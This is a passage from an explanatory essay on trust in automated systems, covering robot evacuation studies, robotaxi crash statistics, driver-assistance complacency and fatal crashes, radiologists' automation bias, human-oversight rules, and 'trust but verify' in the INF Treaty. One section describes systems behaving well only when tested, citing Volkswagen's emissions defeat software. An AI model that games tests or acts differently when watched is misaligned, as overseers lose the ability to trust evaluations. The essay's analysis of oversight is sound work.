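A mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when it was the only guide available, and by at least 33 points when people could follow a crowd instead. This could help to explain the 2016 result, in which a robot with a poor record was the only guide the volunteers had. When the robot stood still and pointed the way, only 27% followed it, even with no crowd and no mistake. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, acknowledges that his laboratory has had mixed results when trying to confirm its simulations with physical robots.

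*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also found that most people in a simulation followed the crowd. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues used virtual reality to simulate a shooting in which a robot gives bad advice after making two navigation errors. They report that participants behaved much as people had in the physical experiments, but give no figures. The evidence suggests that people will readily follow a machine they have seen fail if they lack an obvious alternative, but it does not establish that they will do so in general.

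### What twenty uneventful rides prove

Suppose that a car has the same probability p of failing on every ride, and that each ride is independent of the others. The probability of n rides without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of good rides would be unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

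(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is approximately −3. The equation therefore becomes np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Rides without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
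| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The last row is roughly the standard a driverless car has to meet. If human drivers in a city have about one serious crash every five million miles, their risk on a five-mile trip is about one in a million. After twenty good rides, a passenger still cannot rule out a rate 140,000 times higher. A passenger who took two rides every day would need about 4,100 years without a serious crash to show the car was as safe as a human driver.

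The bound of one crash in seven trips describes only what the twenty rides prove by themselves. No passenger who has taken them believes the car crashes that often, so she must have other reasons for thinking it safe. The bound is also optimistic, because it assumes that the rides represent all the conditions in which she will use the car. If all twenty were on dry afternoons, she has learned little about how the car drives on a wet night. She may also have missed a near-collision while looking at her phone.

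A few rides are much better evidence about a car's comfort than about its safety. Imagine a smooth car that brakes hard on one ride in 20 and a rough one that does so on every second ride. Three rides in a row without hard braking are about seven times as likely in the smooth car. Now imagine a safe car that has a serious crash once in a million rides and a dangerous one that has a crash once in 10,000. Twenty rides without a crash are only 1.002 times as likely in the safe car, so they should hardly change a passenger's opinion about which car she is in. She can therefore have good reason to feel more comfortable after a few rides without having good reason to think a serious crash is less likely than she had thought.

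In the evacuation experiment, all 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly followed it, but the group was so small that, by the same bound, as many as about 21% of people might refuse.

### When quick trust is reasonable

A passenger can have good grounds for trusting a driverless car on her first ride. She may reason that the authorities have permitted the service, that thousands of people use it every day, and that she would probably have heard if it often hurt them. People trust airlines and lifts for similar reasons. This reasoning draws on far more journeys than she could ever take, which makes it better evidence about rare crashes than her own rides.

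One rider told Deng and He that she trusted the car on her first ride because she had not heard of any negative incidents. The strength of that evidence depends on whether news of failures would reach her. Suppose a service has completed 100,000 rides and the public knows of no serious crash. If every serious crash would become public, the rule of three gives a maximum rate of 3 in 100,000 rides. If only half would, the maximum doubles to 6 in 100,000. Both are far above one in a million, so a lack of reported crashes at a small service proves little even when reporting is perfect. A large service can generate enough evidence (Apollo Go had completed 17 million rides by November 2025), but somebody still has to collect and publish its failures.

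A permit is informative only if the regulator examined evidence about serious crashes and would withdraw permission if the record got worse. It is also no evidence of safety in conditions outside the car's operating domain. Passengers have less reason to rely on a permit when the company operates in conditions it has not tested, although one rider complained to Deng and He that companies were avoiding tests of their software's limits by suspending service in extreme weather.

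The popularity of a driverless taxi service is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems. Cai and Wang note that Apollo Go's heavily subsidised fares in Wuhan were about a third of traditional taxi rates, and Deng and He found that people took a first ride mainly because of low cost, recommendations and curiosity. If each passenger is calm because the others are calm, a million passengers may know no more about the risk of a crash than one does. Their journeys are still valuable evidence if someone independent counts what went wrong.

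### How trust falls and recovers

Trust can fall even faster than it rises. In the fourth week of the safari in Ullrich and colleagues' study, the robot failed to feed the cat on three consecutive days. Average trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4, well below where it had started. It fell further among people who had read good reviews (to 3.0) than among those who had read bad ones (to 3.9), perhaps because the first group felt misled. Even one failure can lower trust. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people find their way through a virtual maze with a robot guide, and about half of them reported less trust after it performed poorly.

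A sharp fall in trust can be rational. In the example of the safe car and the dangerous one, a crash is 100 times as likely in the dangerous car, so a crash during one of a passenger's own few rides outweighs any number of good rides she could realistically take. News of one crash in a fleet that has completed millions of rides is much weaker evidence, even if it frightens the public, as the 2018 deaths seem to have done.

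People may also blame every driverless car for one car's mistake. Ma and colleagues point out that a passenger who has a bad taxi ride can blame the driver, but after a bad ride in a driverless car she may blame the whole technology. This is partly justified when the cars run the same software, because a fault in one is probably present in the others, but it is less fair to a rival company's cars.

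Restoring trust depends partly on timing. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot made a mistake and then apologised, promised to do better, or gave people further reasons to trust it. Each approach could work if the robot used it when it next asked people to follow, but none worked when used immediately after the mistake. People may have forgotten the earlier message by the time they had to decide whether to follow. None of these messages makes the robot more reliable, so an apology that restores trust before anyone has fixed the fault produces overtrust.

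Explanations can be more useful, because passengers can sometimes check them. Several of Ma and colleagues' participants wanted to know why a car had braked suddenly, and one recalled that it had helped a lot when a companion told him someone had pulled out in front of them. Robotaxi riders in China also wanted explanations, but one complained to Deng and He that the car always seemed to give the same one, that the traffic was "a bit complex". A sighted passenger who is told that a van has pulled out can look for it, and if there is no van, she has reason to doubt the car's explanations.

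## Why people stop checking a machine that usually works

People who supervise a machine tend to watch it less closely as it improves. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers there automated the tasks they could and left the rest to a human operator, whose job was often to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong.

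### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has usually worked. It differs from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output over other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A driver who stops watching the road after the car has steered well for weeks is complacent. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow on a scan but dismisses it because the software rated the scan normal shows automation bias.

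Complacency and automation bias overlap when a machine fails to raise an alarm and nobody notices. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat following wrong advice as automation bias and failing to cope with missing advice as complacency. Other researchers count both errors as automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and traced them to how people allocate attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when several tasks competed for their attention.

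### How supervision weakens

First, errors become rare, so looking for them is unrewarding. Suppose a woman drives 30 miles of motorway each working day with driver assistance. If the system needs correcting every 10 miles, she corrects it three times a day and has an obvious reason to watch. If it needs correcting every 10,000 miles, she will usually go more than a year without finding anything to correct. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. More happens on a road than on such a display, so the limit for drivers may be different.

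Her attention then moves to something else, such as a phone or a conversation. A year without an error is weak evidence about errors that occur once in several years, for the same reason that twenty good rides prove little about serious crashes. Looking away can still seem reasonable to her, because her own experience suggests that she doesn't need to watch the car.

Operators who only monitor a machine also lose skill. Bainbridge noted that experienced plant operators make a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot the target and have to correct themselves. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may become inexperienced again, yet he has to take over when something is wrong with the plant and he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later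 generations would lack this experience.

People need time to understand a situation before they can take over. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds can't do this. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

A better machine can therefore lead to more accidents. Suppose drivers using one version of a system face 100 dangerous errors a year and miss 1% of them, which causes one crash. A new version makes only 10 such errors, but drivers now pay less attention and miss 20% of them, which causes two crashes. If they missed only 5%, the new version would cause half as many crashes as the old one. The effect of an improvement depends on how much less attention people pay because of it.

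Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes better decisions than a person because it weighs more information than they can follow in the time available, the person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on simulators. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also describes returning control to the operator at intervals as a way to prevent complacency. These remedies take time and money, and Bainbridge observed that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene.

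### Four weeks with driver assistance

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab filmed volunteers as they got used to driver assistance. In their first study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. According to the corrected results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

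*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found no such increase with adaptive cruise control alone. Drivers using it were about as engaged as when driving manually, or more so. This suggests having to steer helps people stay attentive, although few drivers used cruise control by itself once they were familiar with both systems.

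*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to three groups totalling 29 drivers. Two groups were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. The third was highly distracted from the start. Its members did other things for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

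*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), an earlier manuscript of the same study, describes several ways the third group differed from the others. The researchers had recruited people who did a lot of motorway driving, where the system works best, and had emphasised the system's benefits during training, while the other groups had heard more about its limitations. The third group's cars also had more urgent reminders to hold the wheel. With only nine drivers and so many differences, the study can't show which difference mattered. Despite the 17-fold increase, drivers in all three groups had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of their motorway time, and distraction was far more common.

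In another IIHS and MIT study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half of these came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

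From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond quickly without becoming more attentive. Around the time of each reminder, they looked away more and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. Bainbridge described a similar failure in plants that made operators keep a log to hold their attention. The operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

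All these studies were small, and one Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out. They also measured behaviour, not crashes. But they all found that many drivers pay less attention when using driver assistance, and that some of the decline comes with practice.

### Three deaths with a car that drivers were meant to watch, and one with a test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she looked up about a second before the impact and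 began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The video had been playing for the whole 19-minute trip, so the operator's distraction did not result from a long period of monitoring the car that day. The NTSB still considered the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which can build up over many trips.

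Uber had made the operator's attention more important and done little to maintain it. Its engineers had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. They had also programmed the test software to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to respond if the danger was real. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

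Two crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways if they keep watching the road. In February a Ford hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the stationary car's driver. In March another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and killed their drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record that either the Fords or their drivers braked or steered before the crashes.

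BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the rest looking at the car's central screen. The system warned drivers when they looked away for five continuous seconds, but even these brief glances reset the timer. He had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds and had received two warnings, the second eight seconds before the crash.

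In Philadelphia the system recorded the driver as looking ahead, although she was probably using her phone. When investigators had another person in the same position look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified him as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, so her crash is weaker evidence about complacency than the one in San Antonio.

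Both drivers may also have misunderstood what the car could do. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to prevent sudden braking when the system mistakes a sign or bridge for a car. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limitation. A driver whose car had slowed behind moving traffic hundreds of times could easily expect it to stop for a stationary car too.

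These investigations show how supervision can fail, but not how often. US crash reports don't reliably measure the frequency either, because companies often don't know that their systems were involved in a crash. Ford learned of one of the two crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB. Tesla, which detects many crashes through data its cars transmit, accounts for about 85% of the reported incidents involving driver assistance. The NTSB considers the national database incomplete.

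### What driver monitoring can and cannot repair

Better monitoring could have caught the San Antonio driver's pattern of glances. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, requires cars with its top rating to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver had exceeded this limit before he crashed. Euro NCAP also requires systems to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel, as in Philadelphia. The NTSB has recommended that US regulators require similar capabilities.

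IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road, and that many gave reminders that were too late or too weak. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

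But a camera can only measure where a driver is looking, and she can face the road while thinking about something else. The Tesla drivers showed how quickly people learn to satisfy a check without doing what it is meant to encourage. A warning also can't restore lost skill or let a driver immediately understand the traffic around her. The San Antonio driver's last warning came eight seconds before the crash, enough time to look up, but he soon went back to the screen.

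Another approach is to leave the driver with more to do. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares the two types. BlueCruise stays on, so this feature alone doesn't prevent inattention.

### Why Google removed the human supervisor

Google ran into the same problem in its early tests. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexuses to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes one employee who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped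 behind wheel* reports that another user fell asleep, and that the company gave up on the feature a couple of days later.

Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but research on how long people take to resume control was discouraging. In one US government study, some people took as long as 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. A car travelling at 65 mph covers nearly 500 metres in that time. Google decided instead to develop cars that could complete a journey without human intervention, partly because these would also serve people who can't drive.

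The company's account favors its own product, but later field studies and crash investigations support its reasoning. However, removing a supervisor who might have caught some errors does not make the software safer, so the company needs much stronger evidence about the software before it carries passengers. Remote staff can help a car that gets stuck, but that is a different job from watching the road continuously.

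### Doctors who use AI

Doctors reading scans have more time than drivers and can look at the same image again, but they are still prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a score for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

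| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment tested the scores they assigned, and a wrong score does not always mean a missed cancer. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good medical system's should be. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, although radiologists might be even less prepared for them.

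A study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors may also become worse at working without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

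Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could be partly responsible. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. That habit would be easier to reverse, but just as harmful to a patient examined without the software.

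The strongest evidence for AI support comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on high-risk images.

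Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better test, because it includes those radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse by this measure.

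MASAI is consistent with the experiment with false suggestions, because radiologists can be too easily swayed when software is wrong and still do better with it overall, if it is right often enough. The trial compared radiologists using the software with existing practice, before hospitals came to depend on the software. It did not test whether radiologists would keep their skills after many years of using AI.

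### Rules that require a person to be in charge

Governments also use algorithms to help decide who receives benefits or which defendants to release before trial. Because these algorithms can make mistakes, many laws and policies require a person to oversee the decisions. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can legitimise the use of flawed algorithms.

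Suppose that software flags 200 benefit claims a day as possible fraud, and one official has 400 minutes a day to approve or reject the flags, or two minutes per claim. She sees the software's score but not the applicant's bank records, and she has to explain to her manager whenever she disagrees with the software. She will probably catch few errors. Yet the agency can say that a person makes every decision, which may persuade a court or the public to accept software they would otherwise reject.

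Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the proposal and reject it. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas a simple requirement for human review puts it on the official. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide without people.

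Officials may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism focused on the pilots. The autopilot had disconnected and left them in a situation for which automation had given them little practice.

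The Tempe case fits this pattern in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken a company rule against using a phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But only she was held criminally responsible, although Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car, disabled the car's emergency braking and rarely checked its videos.

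Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to make oversight more than a formality. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, benefits and policing, but it does not apply directly to cars. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

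Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 14 should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

Article 14 is probably strongest in letting people override or stop a system. Awareness of automation bias is less likely to help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions and training do not reliably prevent it. The article does not itself require a test of how many errors the overseers catch, which Green wants before an agency uses a system.

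### When human review works

Human review can still work when reviewers have enough time, evidence that does not come from the machine, and the authority to overrule it. The radiologists in MASAI had all three, because they examined the mammograms themselves and decided whether to recall each woman. A driver using BlueCruise can see the road and take the wheel, but if she has looked away she may not have time to do either.

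The benefits official would do better to review 20 claims a day for 20 minutes each, which takes the same 400 minutes. She could read the applicant's records and reach a provisional decision before seeing the score, so that it could not influence her. The agency would have to choose which 20 claims she reviewed and admit that nobody had carefully considered the other 180. Someone who approves a long series of an AI agent's actions must similarly choose between checking all of them superficially and checking some of them well.

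An agency can also measure whether its reviewers catch errors. It could give the official old claims with known answers, including some with false scores, and count how many she corrects. If she corrects 18 of 20 false scores, the agency has some evidence that she can do the job, but even a perfect result would not rule out a miss rate of 14%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The agency should therefore run such tests separately from live decisions, or keep planted errors rare. In a separate test, however, reviewers may check more carefully than usual because they know they are being tested.

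## What "trust but verify" asks, and the objections to it

"Trust but verify" translates a rhyming Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*. The saying is probably newer than it sounds. Vladimir Dal's large nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs contains nothing similar, and the saying seems to have become a set phrase only in 1938. That February, during Stalin's purges, the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* condemned "blind distrust" and told officials to trust and verify instead.

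Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught President Ronald Reagan the phrase "trust but verify." She met him eighteen times from January 1984, according to *The Reagan Years 1984-88* on her website. The Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today* places the lesson just before his 1986 summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Reagan quoted the maxim again in December 1987, when the two men signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev told him, and Reagan replied, "I like it" (Reagan, 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

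Reagan also had an audience at home. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Message Aims at 2 Audiences* quoted a White House official who said that, with ratification ahead, the president had to show people he was realistic about the Soviet Union. A slogan can reassure people even if no checking follows, though in this case there was a great deal of checking.

### What verification meant in the INF Treaty

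The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Under the text published by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1987), each side declared where its missiles and launchers were and updated that information every six months. Each could send inspectors to the declared sites and watch the other destroy its missiles. They agreed not to hide anything covered by the treaty from each other's satellites and set up a joint commission to settle disputes.

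The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections over 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The two sides destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

The hardest site to verify was a factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal and had a very similar first stage. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates day and night, but could not go inside. They could measure and scan any departing railcar that was large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and have its canister opened.

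If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and one were an SS-20 in disguise, opening eight canisters at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be 67%. A secret force large enough to matter would need many missiles, so even a few random checks made cheating risky.

The ban had no end date. Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, although satellite surveillance continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of a violation, and in 2017 Russia began deploying the disputed missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range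 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Continuing the inspections might not have exposed the missile, because inspectors could visit only declared sites.

Verification can therefore provide evidence of a breach without preventing one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which considers agreements to limit superintelligent AI, argues that verification can be useful without giving certainty, and that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

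*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applies Reagan's phrase to companies that build AI, arguing that other people should be able to scrutinise their claims. The comparison with arms control has limits. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have to estimate a car's crash rate. The United States and the Soviet Union could also each refuse to sign a treaty without a right to inspect the other. A pedestrian has no such bargaining power with a robotaxi company and depends on a regulator to demand the evidence.

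### The principle as an argument

Applied to automated decisions, the maxim amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Relying on a system can be worthwhile before anyone fully knows how reliable it is.
2. Ordinary use reveals little about errors that are rare and costly.
3. Independent evidence can reveal more.
4. Reliance should therefore grow only as fast as that evidence, and checking should be fastest where errors could do grave or irreversible harm.

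People can reasonably rely on something before they know everything about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that nearly all practical planning uses more information than a person can gather and verify alone. Waiting for certainty about driverless cars would also be self-defeating, since much of the evidence about serious crashes comes from using the cars on the road. But early reliance may be worthwhile for some people and not for others. A company profits from an early launch while pedestrians bear some of the risk, so the company's willingness to launch is not evidence that the risk is acceptable to pedestrians.

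The claim that ordinary use reveals little about a system's reliability is true for one user but not always for millions. A passenger's twenty good rides prove little, but ten million rides would reveal a great deal if somebody recorded every crash. Other errors stay hidden however many people use the system. If software wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, that person may never learn of the mistake. Ordinary use is usually enough to reveal frequent errors with obvious effects, such as a satnav directing drivers down closed roads.

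The value of additional evidence depends on how independent it is. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours and a hospital adds a second program that also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of tumours. If both learned from the same scans and fail on the same unusual tumours, both could miss the same 10%. A second opinion from a similar AI model has the same weakness.

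The conclusion also requires evidence about the particular task. If an AI agent has drafted 1,000 emails without a mistake, its user has some reason to let it send emails, but almost none to let it delete files that have no backup. The conclusion further assumes that exposing people to an unmeasured risk is generally worse than making them wait for a benefit. People who think delay causes deaths reject this assumption.

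### Whether checking excludes trust

Some philosophers would say that "trust but verify" contradicts itself. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a man trusts a friend to drive straight home but secretly follows her, he no longer trusts her. For Nguyen, trusting something means no longer questioning it, so checking seems to exclude trust by definition. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) contrasts such views with Mayer and colleagues' definition, which does not rule out monitoring.

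The encyclopedia describes a precaution that seems compatible with trust, in which a parent buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car. Insurance limits the damage if the teenager crashes, whereas following him is an attempt to stop him from misbehaving. By this distinction, seat belts and backup files are compatible with trusting a machine, but most verification is not, because it is meant to find out whether the machine will fail.

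A better reply is that one person can trust while another checks. A woman can step into a lift without thinking about the cable because an inspector has checked it. She has the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, and the inspection gives her a good reason for it. The same person can also check first and trust later, as a senior surgeon does when she supervises a new colleague for several months and then lets him operate alone.

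Verification moves some of the trust to the inspector, who may be careless or too friendly with the company. Anyone appointed to check the inspector could have the same faults. The INF Treaty avoided much of this problem because each side was inspected by its rival, which wanted to catch violations. Publishing crash records can have a similar effect, since competitors, journalists and injured people's lawyers have reasons to look for faults in them.

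People often trust a system and still check it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. About 37% generally trusted the answers, while 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17, so more trusting users in this group are unlikely to check much less. Most respondents were students, and people may check less than they say. The result may also not apply to driverless cars, because looking up a fact is much easier than watching a motorway for hours.

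*Never trust, always verify* (2022) takes its title from a rival maxim in computer security and applies it to AI. Under this "zero-trust" approach, verification starts with the first interaction and never stops. This suits a network, where a computer can check a user's credentials in a fraction of a second, but it suits medicine less well, because a radiologist who repeated all of the software's work would save no time. Even a zero-trust network has to rely on whatever carries out the checks.

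### Whether checking damages trust

Monitoring can damage relationships between people. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 experiment in which participants supervised two fictitious subordinates. The two did similar work, but the participants put more trust in the one they had monitored less. Monitoring can also weaken employees' motivation by suggesting that their manager expects them to shirk.

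Checking a car cannot offend it, and on many of the philosophical accounts that *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reviews, people can only rely on an AI, not trust it, so there would be no relationship to damage. But the people around a machine can still resent being monitored. A doctor may stop overruling the software if her hospital records every disagreement as a possible mistake, and an engineer who expects blame for each fault he reports may report fewer.

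Another result from Schweitzer and colleagues applies more directly to machines. In one experiment, 182 people played in pairs. In each round the first player could give the second up to five points, which the experimenters quadrupled, and the second player decided how many to return. Some second players knew in advance which rounds their partner would see. Across the studies, such players cooperated when they expected to be seen and exploited their partners when they did not. The first players took the good behaviour they observed as a sign of trustworthiness, so they trusted their partners too much in the rounds they could not see.

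A machine can behave differently during a test without having motives. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A company could also tune a driverless car for an announced test route without intending to deceive anyone. Inspectors should therefore choose some tests without warning, as the Americans did with the canisters at Votkinsk.

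### O'Neill on trust and accountability

Onora O'Neill objects to making trust itself the goal. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that people should aim to trust only those who deserve it. On this view, a rise in the share of Americans who feel comfortable in driverless cars is good only if the cars are safe enough to justify their comfort.

She also criticized much of the checking she saw in British public services. Targets and performance indicators took up professionals' time and encouraged them to improve the numbers instead of the work. A regulator could make the same mistake by rewarding a robotaxi company for having few sudden stops, since the company could meet the target with cars that brake too late.

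O'Neill proposed "intelligent accountability", in which institutions have some freedom to run themselves but must account for their work to independent people with the time and expertise to judge it. The public also needs information it can assess. Releasing millions of lines of sensor data would make a company more transparent without helping a passenger decide whether to get in. O'Neill's criticism is compatible with verification, but it is a reason to judge checks by the faults they find rather than by how much paperwork they produce.

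### When the user cannot check

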